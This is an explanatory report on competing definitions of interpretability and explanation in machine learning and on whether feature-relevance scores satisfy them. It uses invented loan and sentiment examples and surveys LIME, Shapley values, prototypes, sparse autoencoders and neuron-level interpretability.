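# Definitions of interpretability and explanation in machine learning, and which of them support feature-relevance explanations

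## Predictions, features and relevance scores

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that tries to make the behaviour of trained models understandable to people. It overlaps heavily with interpretable machine learning, and many writers use the two names interchangeably. One of its most common products is the feature-relevance explanation, also called a feature attribution. It explains a single prediction by giving each part of the model's input a relevance score, a number for how much that part counted. A bank might use one to find out why its model classified an application as a rejection, and a radiologist might use one to see which area of a scan led to a prediction of a tumour.

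Researchers disagree about whether such a list of numbers counts as an explanation, and much of the disagreement comes from differing definitions. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) found no clear consensus on what interpretability means. One earlier definition describes it as the ability to provide explanations in terms a person can understand, but the survey notes that "explanation" is itself still elusive.

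### Models and their predictions

A trained model is a function that takes a list of features, x₁, x₂ and so on, and returns an output f(x), the prediction. A feature is one part of the input, such as a pixel in a photograph, a word in an email or an applicant's income. The output may be a quantity, such as the price of a house, or a score for each of several classes, such as "boat" and "car". With class scores, the model's decision is usually the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, until the outputs fit a large collection of examples. The weights stay fixed after training, and the resulting function is what needs to be explained.

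A person can read the function directly if the model is small. But a deep neural network passes its input through many layers of simple calculations, and a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications. Molnar notes in *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a textbook on the subject, that nobody can follow the path from input to output by hand.

Developers can respond in two broad ways. They can restrict training to models that people can read, such as a short decision tree or a formula with a few terms. Molnar calls this interpretability by design. Or they can train whatever model predicts best and compute an explanation afterwards, called a post hoc explanation. Some post hoc methods use the model's internal weights. Others only change the inputs and record how the output changes, so they work on any model.

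*Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) takes a post hoc approach. It explicitly limits its aim to characterising how a network's output depends on its input, leaving aside what the network's internal representations mean. Relevance scores have the same limit. They relate each feature to the output without describing what happens in between, even when the method that computes them uses the network's layers.

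Explaining one prediction is a narrower task than describing a whole model. A global description covers the model's behaviour across all inputs, or on average over a dataset, whereas a local explanation covers one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?* that a feature with great influence across the model may matter little in a particular case, and vice versa.

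Montavon and colleagues motivate local explanation by the limits of global explanation. They first look for a prototype, an input that represents what the network has learned about a class, by searching for an input to which the network assigns the class with high probability. But a class may have several quite different kinds of typical member, and then no single prototype represents it fully. The search can be kept close to a particular input of interest, but the tighter the restriction, the more the prototype resembles that input, until it is merely a copy and carries no information. They therefore turn to relevance scores, which identify the features that make a particular picture count as a boat for the network, rather than produce a good example of a boat.

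### What relevance scores look like

Relevance scores for an image are usually shown as a heatmap. Montavon and colleagues show a photograph that a network classifies as "boat" next to a map of the same photograph in which the pixels with high relevance scores appear in red. A colour pixel consists of three values, for red, green and blue, so the method yields three scores per pixel, which can be added to get a single score. Scores can also be added over larger areas. Montavon and colleagues describe an earlier study that compared the total relevance inside the box around an object with the total for the rest of the picture, to measure how much the classifier relied on the object and how much on its surroundings.

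Explanations of text classifications generally highlight words. Ribeiro and colleagues built LIME, a tool that does this for any classifier. To explain how a document was classified, LIME makes many copies of it, removes random words from each, and runs the classifier on them. It then fits a weighted sum to the results, with one weight per word, and counts copies closer to the original more heavily. LIME limits the number of words in the sum to keep it readable. The weights are the relevance scores, which LIME displays in a bar chart beside the highlighted text.

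Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example shows why relevance scores are useful. They trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly classified 94% of the posts held back from training. However, the explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection to either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the dataset that would not help it classify other texts. Readers could not see this from the accuracy figure, but they could see it from a short list of words because they already knew that those words were irrelevant to the subject. A similar list of unfamiliar features, such as the concentrations of forty obscure proteins, would not have helped most readers.

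The features in an explanation can differ from the ones the model computes with. Many text classifiers turn each word into a long row of numbers. Scores for the individual numbers would be of little use to a reader, so LIME scores whole words. For images, it scores patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Somebody has to choose these units, and the choice limits what the scores can convey. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of highlighted patches can convey the sepia tone, because it covers the whole picture.

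A bar chart is enough to show the relevance scores for a row in a table, where the features are few and already have names. The sign of each score shows whether the feature counts for or against the prediction, and the size shows how much. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts flu, with sneezing and headache counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counting against it.

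The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes the attribution behind each of these pictures as a list of numbers, one per feature, that divides up the credit or blame for one prediction. In most of the methods it covers, the numbers are meant to add up to the prediction for this input minus the prediction for a reference input, such as an input of all zeros, a blurred version of the image, or the population average. The scores are relative to this reference, which is easy to overlook because a heatmap or bar chart looks much the same whichever reference the designer picked.

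### A refused loan application

A small invented case makes the arithmetic visible. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 0.5 × income in thousands − 10 × missed payments + 2 × years in current job

and accepts anyone who scores 10 or above. The average applicant earns 40 thousand, has missed one payment and has spent five years in the job, which gives a score of 20. Another applicant earns 30 thousand, has missed three payments and has six years in the job. This applicant scores −3, and the lender refuses the loan.

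We can compare the refused applicant with the average one by multiplying the difference between their values for each feature by that feature's weight in the formula.

| Feature | Weight | Average applicant | Points | Refused applicant | Points | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 0.5 | 40 | 20 | 30 | 15 | −5 |
| Missed payments | −10 | 1 | −10 | 3 | −30 | −20 |
| Years in job | 2 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 12 | +2 |
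| Total | | | 20 | | −3 | −23 |

The contributions −5, −20 and +2 are the relevance scores. They add up to −23, the change from 20 to −3. On a bar chart, missed payments would have a long bar to the left, income a short bar to the left, and years in job a very short bar to the right.

Another way to get these numbers is to start with the average applicant and swap in the refused applicant's details one at a time. Changing the income takes the score from 20 to 15, changing the missed payments takes it to −5, and changing the years in the job brings it back up to −3. The order makes no difference because the formula only adds its terms, and no feature alters the effect of another. The contributions therefore equal the Shapley values, which come from a rule in game theory for dividing a total among players by averaging each player's contribution over every order in which they could arrive. *Explaining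 individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) derives this simple form for linear models, assuming the features are statistically independent. Molnar uses the same calculation to argue that the line between readable models and post hoc explanations is blurry, because multiplying out a linear formula and subtracting the averages gives a quantity that people usually class as a post hoc explanation.

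The example also shows the difference between a feature's global weight, which applies across the whole model, and its local contribution to one person's result relative to a reference. Missed payments have the largest weight in the formula, at ten points each, but an applicant with exactly one missed payment would get a contribution of zero for that feature because one is the average.

American lenders were comparing applicants with averages in much this way before the current explanation tools existed. US rules require a lender to give the principal reasons for a refusal. *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on those rules, accepts several ways of choosing the reasons when the lender uses a scoring system. One is to pick the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. In the example, these are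 missed payments, at 20 points below, followed by income, at 5 below. Another is to compare the applicant with people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, which could change the gaps and possibly their order.

The list omits the pass mark of 10. Its three numbers account only for the 23 points between this applicant and the average one. An applicant who received only the list would learn that missed payments lowered the score most, but not that the application fell 13 points short. There are also other ways to score the same applicant, and *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows that the calculation changes if one explains the yes-or-no decision instead of the score behind it.

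### The question for each definition

If the lender gives the refused applicant these three features with their contributions, whether the applicant has received an explanation depends on how one defines an explanation. The choice of definition has practical consequences. The CFPB lets a lender name a factor without describing how or why it counted against the applicant, whereas a ruling by the European Union's Court of Justice, summarised in the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), requires a company to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets the person understand which personal data it used and how. In *Credit where credit is due*, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to judge credit decisions, some of them faulty, and found that how well they did so varied with the type of explanation they saw.

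So the question to put to every definition is whether a list like the loan applicant's can satisfy it. There are three possible verdicts:

- **Yes, as it stands.** Features with scores are already the kind of thing the definition calls for.
- **Yes, under a condition.** Some lists satisfy the definition and others fail it, and one has to name what makes the difference. The scores might have to reflect accurately what the model computes, for instance, or the recipient might have to be able to make sense of the features.
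- **No.** The definition calls for something of another kind, and more accurate scores would not help.

This test is this report's own, and the works discussed here do not grade definitions this way. A pass is not an endorsement of any particular tool, because a definition can allow lists of scored features in principle while a given method assigns the wrong scores.

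## Interpretation and explanation according to Montavon, Samek and Müller

Montavon and colleagues wrote their two definitions for a tutorial at a 2017 signal-processing conference, and a journal published the text in its 2018 volume. They noted that people used "understanding", "interpreting" and "explaining" in various senses, and wanted to define the words before describing any methods.

Under Definition 1, an interpretation is "the mapping of an abstract concept", such as the class "boat", "into a domain that the human can make sense of". Under Definition 2, an explanation is a "collection of features of the interpretable domain", namely those that "have contributed for a given example" to the model's decision. The decision can be a classification or a regression (the prediction of a quantity).

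The published version follows Definition 2 with two sentences that are missing from the 2017 preprint by Montavon and colleagues. According to the first, relevance scores can supplement the features and indicate how much each one contributed. According to the second, the explanation will in practice be a list of numbers as long as the input, with positive scores for relevant features and zeros for the rest. The two sentences are slightly inconsistent. If scores are a supplement, a text with a few highlighted words and no numbers is already an explanation, whereas the second sentence makes scores essential. On either reading, the refused loan applicant's list looks very much like what Montavon and colleagues had in mind.

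The tutorial covers only post hoc methods and how a model's output depends on its input, and both definitions share these limits. Montavon, Samek and Müller call this a functional understanding. Someone with a functional understanding of the lender's model knows that each missed payment lowers the score by ten points, but may not know whether the software stores this as a formula, a lookup table or a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) require more than agreement on outputs. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they call an explanation faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the activations inside the model, layer by layer. A list of relevance scores has no intermediate steps, so it fails their standard however accurate it is.

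### From a class to a prototype

An image classifier typically has one output neuron per class. The "boat" neuron produces only a number, so nobody can see a boat by looking at it. Interpreting the neuron in the sense of Definition 1 requires turning what it responds to into something visible. For this, the tutorial uses activation maximisation, which constructs a prototype of the class.

Training holds the example inputs fixed and adjusts the weights. Activation maximisation does the reverse: it holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input. At each step it computes how the class probability would respond to a small change in each pixel, and then shifts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. The search looks for the input x that maximises

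log p(c | x) − λ‖x‖²

Here p(c | x) is the probability the network assigns to class c for input x, ‖x‖² is the sum of the squared input values, and λ is a positive number chosen by the user. The second term, called the regulariser, penalises inputs far from zero, so a pixel only moves away from zero if the gain in class probability outweighs the penalty. With photographs, this produces a mostly grey image with a few edges and patches of colour. The network responds strongly to this image, but it can look unnatural.

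The invented lender's formula shows how this can happen. Its weights were 0.5 for income in thousands, −10 for missed payments and 2 for years in the job. If the credit score replaces the log probability and λ is 1, the best value for each feature is half its weight. This gives an income of 0.25 thousand, minus five missed payments and one year in the job. Such an applicant scores about 52, far above the pass mark of 10, but cannot exist. The regulariser keeps the numbers small, but it contains no information about which applicants are possible.

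Montavon and colleagues therefore replace the regulariser with what they call an expert, a second model that estimates how probable an input is in real data. The search then maximises

log p(c | x) + log p(x)

By Bayes' rule, p(c | x) p(x) = p(x | c) p(c), and p(c) does not depend on x. So the search finds the most probable input for the class, to the extent that the two models are accurate. Another variant uses a generator, a network that turns abstract codes into realistic pictures, and searches over the codes instead of the pixels.

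Montavon, Samek and Müller tried three ways of finding prototypes for a network that recognises handwritten digits, using a simple regulariser, an expert and a generator. The network classified every prototype with full certainty, but only the expert and the generator produced sharp, realistic digits, so the realism evidently comes from them and not from the classifier. They recommend a weak expert for checking a classifier for faults, because a very strong one can hide faults by steering the search towards familiar-looking inputs. For learning about a concept that the network already predicts correctly, they recommend an expert as close to the real data as possible.

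Both kinds of prototype, grey images with a few edges and realistic digits, satisfy Definition 1. The definition requires only that people can make sense of the domain, in this case images, and not of the particular image they get.

### Whether people understand prototypes

Several experiments have tested this. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) studied units in the intermediate layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They showed participants reference images that activated a unit very strongly or very weakly, then asked which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic prototypes as references, participants chose correctly 82% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With ordinary photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline,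 they reached 92% and were also faster and more confident. When participants saw only one reference image, accuracy fell to 65% with synthetic prototypes and 73% with photographs. Experts in neural networks did no better than lay people.

So people do learn something about a unit from constructed prototypes, though less than from well-chosen photographs. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, extended the test to nine networks and 767 units, and collected more than 130,000 responses. Photographs were again more helpful than synthetic images for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to understand than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old by then.

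For two of the networks, they also tested a slightly harder version of the task. In the easy version, people chose between one of the most activating photographs in the dataset and one of the least activating. When the researchers used slightly less extreme photographs, accuracy with synthetic prototypes dropped close to chance. People who have seen a prototype can apparently recognise the extreme cases but predict little about how the unit will respond to anything else.

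Even the scores on the easy version are probably too high. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated this version for two of the networks, but replaced the strongly activating references with images from the middle of the ranking, which reveal almost nothing about the unit. Accuracy should have fallen to 50%, but it was 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32. Participants could use the weakly activating images to work out what the unit does not respond to, and then pick the other photograph. ResNet-50 had the higher raw score, 83% against 80%, but ViT-B/32 looks more readable after correction because its score is further above its own baseline.

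Most of this evidence concerns units inside the network, whereas the tutorial's prototypes represent output classes. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports an experiment on output units with 174 participants. They saw two copies of the same photograph, each with a different part covered, and judged which copy would activate the unit more strongly. Their performance depended significantly on the technique used to make the prototypes, and also on the network.

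In all of these experiments, participants look at images and try to work out what the images have in common. Blandfort, Hees and Patton (2018) object in *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* that Definition 1 leaves this activity out. They argue that human interpretation usually goes from something concrete, such as a picture or a text, to its more abstract meaning, whereas Definition 1 goes from the abstract to the concrete. They accept that Definition 1 may suit the tutorial's purpose, but their own definition allows any kind of input, calls the output a meaning, and always names a bearer, the person or model that does the interpreting. Under their definition, a network that labels a photograph "boat" is interpreting the photograph.

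The objection is fair about ordinary usage, but the two definitions can also describe successive steps. Activation maximisation produces an image for a neuron, and a person then infers from the image what the neuron responds to. Definition 1 covers only the first step, and the second can go wrong without anyone noticing. Colin and colleagues asked people to describe internal features of six vision models in their own words and to rate their confidence. Participants were most confident about the features of a model called DINOv2, but their descriptions agreed less for that model than for any other.

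### From the typical case to the single input

Montavon and colleagues consider restricting the search by adding a term η‖x − x₀‖², which penalises distance from the chosen input x₀. In the loan example, as η grows, a search anchored to the refused applicant would eventually return that applicant's own income, missed payments and years in the job, which would be correct but useless.

They then ask "what features of x make it representative of the concept" instead of asking for a good prototype of the class. They present this as a way to interpret the concept locally, so in their scheme an explanation is derived from interpretation and narrowed to one input. This is also why Definition 2 refers to the interpretable domain, since the features have to come from the same readable space as the prototype.

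However, an explanation under Definition 2 is more limited than a prototype, because it can only select from the features of the given input, while a prototype can contain anything the search produces.

### Definition 2, clause by clause

The word "contributed" is hard to apply when the evidence is the absence of something. Suppose a filter flags an email as suspicious because it has no greeting. The missing greeting is not among the words in the email, so highlighting words cannot show the reason.

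How serious this problem is depends on how the input encodes an absence. An image has a pixel at every position, even in a gap. In the tutorial's example, a handwritten 8 has a break in its upper loop. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time, gives negative scores to the pixels in the break.

In a table, an absence is often recorded as a value, such as zero missed payments, so the method has to be able to assign a nonzero contribution to a feature whose value is zero. One method in the tutorial multiplies each input value by the rate at which the output changes with it, so a feature counts only if it is present and the model reacts to it. If each missed payment lowers the output by 10, an applicant with none would get 0 × −10 = 0 for that feature. Comparing this applicant with the average applicant, who has missed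 one payment, would give +10. Definition 2 does not determine which of these numbers is the contribution, and there are several competing rules for calculating it.

The pixels in the break in the 8 count against the decision, but the sentence added to the published definition mentions only positive scores and zeros. The refused loan raises the same problem. Reversing the signs of the contributions to explain the refusal gives +20 for missed payments, +5 for income and −2 for years in the job. The years in the job did not help produce the refusal, so on a strict reading they do not belong in the collection. Leaving them out would hide the one fact in the applicant's favour, and the remaining scores would no longer add up to the total. In practice, Montavon, Samek and Müller keep negative scores and try to limit how many there are. For their digit classifier, they prefer a setting of LRP that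 makes 5% of the relevance negative over one that makes 30% negative in a seemingly random pattern.

Some lists of features don't qualify as explanations, because the features must be "features of the interpretable domain". Montavon and colleagues count images and texts as interpretable because people can look at images and read texts. They exclude abstract vector spaces, such as the rows of numbers that represent words inside a text classifier, and inputs with undocumented features.

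Suppose the lender had bought its data from a broker, and the column for missed payments was labelled only V17. The applicant's list would then read: income −5, V17 −20, years in job +2. The numbers are as accurate as before, but the applicant can no longer tell what the largest one refers to, and under Definition 2 it should not count as part of an explanation. An employee with the broker's codebook could still read it. Whether the list is an explanation therefore depends on the reader, although Definition 1 refers only to "the human". The tutorial's examples include recordings of brain activity and DNA sequences, which specialists can read and most people cannot.

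People can also understand a domain as a whole without being able to interpret its elements. They understand photographs, for example, but learn nothing from the colour of one pixel. Blandfort and colleagues do not expect analyses at the level of pixels or characters to reveal much. Montavon and colleagues address this by summing scores over larger regions.

The phrase "for a given example" limits an explanation to a single case. The tutorial describes two classifiers that recognised horses about equally well. For one photograph, heatmaps showed that the deep network relied on the outline of the horse, while an older type of model relied mostly on a copyright tag. Under Definition 2, each heatmap is a complete explanation of one decision. But a single heatmap could not show the more important finding that many horse pictures in the dataset carried the tag, and that the older model's accuracy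 would therefore drop without it.

The most problematic word in the definition is "collection". A collection has members but no relations between them, and features often matter only in combination. For example, suppose two invented models score how positive a text is, and each is given the phrase "not bad" or only part of it.

| Words the model sees | Output of model A | Output of model B |
|---|---|---|
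| Neither word | 0 | 0 |
| "not" only | 0 | 5 |
| "bad" only | 0 | 5 |
| "not" and "bad" | 10 | 10 |

Model A has learned the phrase "not bad". Model B adds five points for each word, so it would treat "bad" by itself as praise. When Shapley values are computed for "not bad" in model A, whichever word is added second contributes all ten points, so each word gets five on average. In model B, each word always contributes five. The scores are therefore identical, although only model A is sensible.

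### Scores for logical formulas

Montavon and Müller later helped develop a remedy for this last problem. In *Towards Symbolic XAI*, Schnake, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues (2025) assign relevance to logical formulas about features, which they call queries, such as "this word and that word are both present" or "this word is present without that one".

The method first splits the prediction into one term for every subset of features. In one version, the term for a single word is the model's output when it sees only that word. The term for a pair is the output for both words minus the two single terms, so it captures what the words add by occurring together. If f(S) is the output when the model sees only the features in S, and f is zero when it sees nothing, the term for a subset L is

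μ(L) = Σ (−1)^(|L| − |S|) f(S), summed over all subsets S of L

where the bars denote the number of features in a set. In the example above, model A has terms of 0 for "not", 0 for "bad" and 10 for the pair. Model B has 5, 5 and 0. Both sets of terms add up to the prediction of 10, but the two models no longer look alike.

The relevance of a query is the sum of the terms for all subsets in which the query is true. The query "not and bad" scores 10 for model A and 0 for model B, while "not without bad" scores 0 for model A and 5 for model B. Ordinary relevance scores are a special case. If the query is only that one feature is present, and each term is divided by the size of its subset, the result is the Shapley value of that feature.

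Users can write their own queries or have the method search for the one that best matches the pattern of terms. The number of terms doubles with every additional feature, so Schnake and colleagues compute them only for subsets of up to four features.

They tried the method on BERT, a language model trained here to judge whether texts are positive. For the sentence "That was not bad", LRP gave high scores to both "not" and "bad". In the queries, the combination had high relevance, but each word without the other had little.

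They also examined 36 sentences in which "but" joins two opposing judgements, such as "Strange it is, but delightfully so". The best query usually combined the presence of words after "but" with the absence of words before it, which suggested that the model largely ignores the first half of such sentences. To check this, the researchers gave the model only the second half. Its accuracy on 410 sentences barely changed, from 84.63% to 84.39%. This test is better evidence than a plausible-looking formula because the explanation led to a prediction that could have failed.

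A second test is less convincing. Schnake and colleagues show that their queries are better than single-word scores at choosing which words to delete in order to raise or lower the output. But in the version of the method described above, the relevance of a word's absence is by construction the model's output without that word, so the test measures nearly the same thing that the method computes.

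The queries do not solve the problem of the missing greeting either, because they only cover the absence of words that the text contains and the calculation removes. They do provide the information about combinations that a plain list lacks, but they go beyond Definition 2 because the scored items are now formulas. A reader has to understand the logical relations in these formulas as well as the words.

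### Internal features and the interpretable domain

The tutorial treats the input as readable and the inside of the network as unreadable. Later researchers have increasingly explained predictions by internal features, which are properties that the network computes between input and output. Concept relevance propagation was an early step in this direction. As Schnake and colleagues describe it, the method finds the parts of a network that correspond to a concept, such as a dog's eyes or snout, and passes relevance back only through those parts, producing a separate heatmap for each concept. The tutorial had already suggested filtering relevance in this way. Because the final explanation is still given in pixels, the method arguably stays within the interpretable domain.

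Sparse autoencoders depart further from Definition 2. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of one layer as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, in the hope that each entry stands for a single concept. Colin and colleagues trained such dictionaries, with 3,840 or 7,680 entries, for their six vision models. They then selected the three entries that contributed most to a classifier's prediction for a given image. This fits Definition 2 except that the features are directions in an abstract vector space, which the tutorial gives as an example of a domain that is not interpretable.

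The definition could be saved by admitting an internal feature to the interpretable domain once somebody has interpreted it successfully in the sense of Definition 1. Experiments, rather than the type of data, would then determine whether a feature belongs to the domain. In one such experiment, Colin and colleagues showed people a synthetic prototype for each entry, together with nine photographs and heatmaps of where the entry responds in them. Participants then clicked where they expected the entry to respond in a new image. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is the maximum, the score was 86 for the larger of two models trained on labelled images and between 71 and 80 for the four newer general-purpose models.

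People could therefore read these features to some extent, but not equally well in every model. Automatic measures are a poor substitute for asking people. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that established measures of the interpretability of such features did not correlate with one another or with a score that the researchers had validated in a user study.

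Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because single neurons seemed unreadable. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, citing a vision-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenged this view in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, finding that neurons in language models can serve as a set of features as sparse as that of a sparse autoencoder.

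In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in an essay called *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata audited Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* gives a preliminary estimate that nearly 90% of the poles have one main job and about 7% have two related ones. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports a similar change for GPT-2 XL, an older model. In 2023 Cammarata could interpret only 1.7% of its neurons, but now finds one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500. Under the new interpretation, the neuron for cats and cars responds to pointed shapes. IBTimes UK reports that it also reacts to fox faces and V-shaped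 flames, and that Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis.

The size of the advance is in dispute. In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the work important but points out that the jump from 1.7% to 90% is not a like-for-like comparison. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK. He also doubts that knowing part of what a neuron does can guarantee a complete picture, Hindustan Times reports.

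Nanda's first point applies to Definition 2. The phrase "pointed shapes" covers cats, foxes, car fronts and pool tables, but a person had to come up with it, and a different phrase might cover a different set of images equally well. The definition doesn't specify how well people must understand a feature before it belongs to the interpretable domain. This hardly matters for words and named table columns, because readers know what they mean, but the whole value of an explanation based on neurons may depend on how well people understand them. A list that gives 40% of the relevance to "pointed shapes" will mislead its reader if the neuron was responding to something else.

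### How other researchers used the definitions

The definitions soon appeared in surveys. Hohman, Kahng and colleagues (2018) repeat both in *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* and then report the social-science criticism that AI researchers rely too much on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation.

Roscher, Bohn and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Machine Learning for Scientific Insights and Discoveries*, also quote both definitions but distinguish interpretation from explanation differently. They discuss LIME, LRP and heatmaps under interpretation. They argue that a collection of such results becomes an explanation only when someone adds context from knowledge of the field and relates it to the purpose of the analysis. Asking why a model made a decision calls for a different explanation than asking why it treated two similar cases differently. They also cite an earlier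 survey, which observed that such definitions assume the terms in an explanation need no explanation themselves.

Under the original definition, the refused applicant's list is an explanation once the lender has computed it. For Roscher and colleagues, it would be an interpretation, which a person who knows about lending could use to explain the refusal. People who quote the same definition can therefore disagree about whether relevance scores are explanations. Roscher and colleagues were writing about the natural sciences, where a list of relevant variables is usually the start of an investigation, so their stricter view makes sense there.

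As written, Definition 2 directly supports feature-relevance explanations because it describes them. The loan applicant's list satisfies it, as does any list whose features belong to a domain people can read. Only this condition involves the human recipient. Samek and Müller wrote about recipients in 2019, but the definition does not require the applicant to have asked for these numbers, to receive them, to understand what they imply or to be able to do anything with them.

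## Interpretability as a property of the model

Definition 2 requires readable features but sets no requirements for the model. The lender could use a three-term formula or a network with a billion weights, and the refused applicant's list would count as an explanation in both cases. Other definitions require that a person can follow how the model works. Under the stricter versions, a list computed afterwards cannot make a model interpretable if nobody can follow how it works.

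### Three kinds of transparency

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized researchers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant. He concluded that the word covers several distinct ideas, some about transparency (how the model works) and others about post hoc explanation (what else people can learn from the model).

Lipton divides transparency into three kinds. Simulatability applies to the whole model and requires that a person can take the input and the parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in a reasonable time. Decomposability requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive meaning, so the lender's unexplained column V17 would fail. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure. Training a linear model provably arrives at a unique solution, but nobody can guarantee in advance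 that training a deep network will work on a new problem.

The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency as nested levels, so that a simulatable model also has the other two properties. Lipton's wording doesn't imply this. A tree that splits once on V17 and once on V23, two obscure features, is simulatable because a person can easily work through it by hand, but it isn't decomposable if its user doesn't know what the features measure.

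Lipton also argues that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not inherently interpretable. A large enough one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. Linear models often need heavily engineered features to match the accuracy of deep networks, and with those features they are no longer decomposable.

### Understandable to a human

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) drew on a dictionary entry to define interpretability as the ability "to explain or to present in understandable terms" to a person. They did not formally define explanation or specify whether the model itself must have this ability. If it must, their definition describes a readable model, but if a separate tool may supply the ability, LIME can make any classifier interpretable.

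Biran and Cotton call systems interpretable if "their operations can be understood by a human", as quoted in the review *Explain To Decide* (2023). Relevance scores don't describe these operations. The definition doesn't specify whether a person has to understand each operation separately, which Lipton calls decomposability, or all of them together, which he calls simulatability.

*A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* adopts Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition and clarifies two vague phrases in it, "explanations" and "understandable terms". Explanations should ideally be if-then rules, or something that people can turn into such rules, and the terms should come from knowledge of the field. The survey allows for many rules and explicitly rejects simulatability as a requirement. It counts even the source code of the Linux operating system as interpretable, although the code might overwhelm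 a developer.

### Models that developers constrain to be readable

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) treats interpretability as something developers build into a model during training. She describes an interpretable model as one "constrained in model form" so that it is useful to someone or respects what people know about the domain. A constraint might limit the number of terms, or require the output to rise whenever a certain feature rises.

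Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, express this as a training objective. The developer looks for the model that minimises

average error on the training data + C × interpretability penalty

where C sets how much accuracy the developer would give up for readability. For a list of rules, the penalty can be the number of rules. With C at 0.01, training adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The right penalty differs between domains. Short lists of features suit tables, but nobody would find an image classifier more readable because it used only a few pixels.

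These authors use "interpretable" and "explainable" in incompatible ways. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* treats them as synonyms. Rudin distinguishes them sharply, saying that people can read an interpretable model directly, whereas an explanation is a second model that imitates an unreadable one. Montavon and colleagues differ from both, using "interpreting" a class to mean turning it into something like a picture. The claim that relevance scores make a network interpretable can therefore be true under one paper's definition and false under another's, even if both papers' authors agree about the scores.

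### Three test cases

The differences are clear in a linear model with ten thousand features, a decision tree twenty questions deep, and a five-line scoring rule. The scoring rule, a real one that Rudin reproduces, estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of release from prison. It adds one point for each of four facts, including at least two prior arrests and an age at release of 18 to 24, and subtracts one for release at 40 or over. A 20-year-old with two prior arrests and no other points scores 2, which corresponds to an estimated risk of 73.1%.

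| Requirement | Linear model, 10,000 features | Tree, 20 questions deep | Five-line scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulatable | No | One prediction yes, whole tree no | Yes |
| Decomposable | Yes, if the features have plain meanings | Yes, on the same condition | Yes |
| Algorithmically transparent | Largely | Doubtful with the usual training | Largely |
| Presentable in understandable terms | Depends on the presentation | Depends on the presentation | Yes |
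| Operations a human can understand | Singly yes, together no | Singly yes, together no | Yes |
| Constrained to be readable | Barely | Barely | Yes |
| Expressible as logical rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions, since none of the authors ran all three models through them.

At five seconds per multiplication, a person would need about fourteen hours to work through the linear model. But if its features are words and an email contains sixty of them, all the other terms are zero, so the sum is short. Each weight also has a plain meaning, although it can still mislead. Lipton says that a model this large may be less transparent than a small network, whereas *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* calls it interpretable.

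A full decision tree of depth 20 has 2²⁰ leaves, or about a million. Nobody can take in the whole tree, but each prediction requires answering only twenty questions. Lipton therefore suggests that simulatability may have two versions, one based on the size of the model and one based on the computation needed for a single prediction. Rudin and colleagues point out that the usual training procedure chooses one question at a time and never revises it, so nobody knows how far the resulting tree falls short of the best one. On one standard test dataset, this procedure produced a tree with 16 leaves and 69.44% accuracy on new cases, while a method that optimises the whole tree produced one with 9 leaves and 73.15% accuracy.

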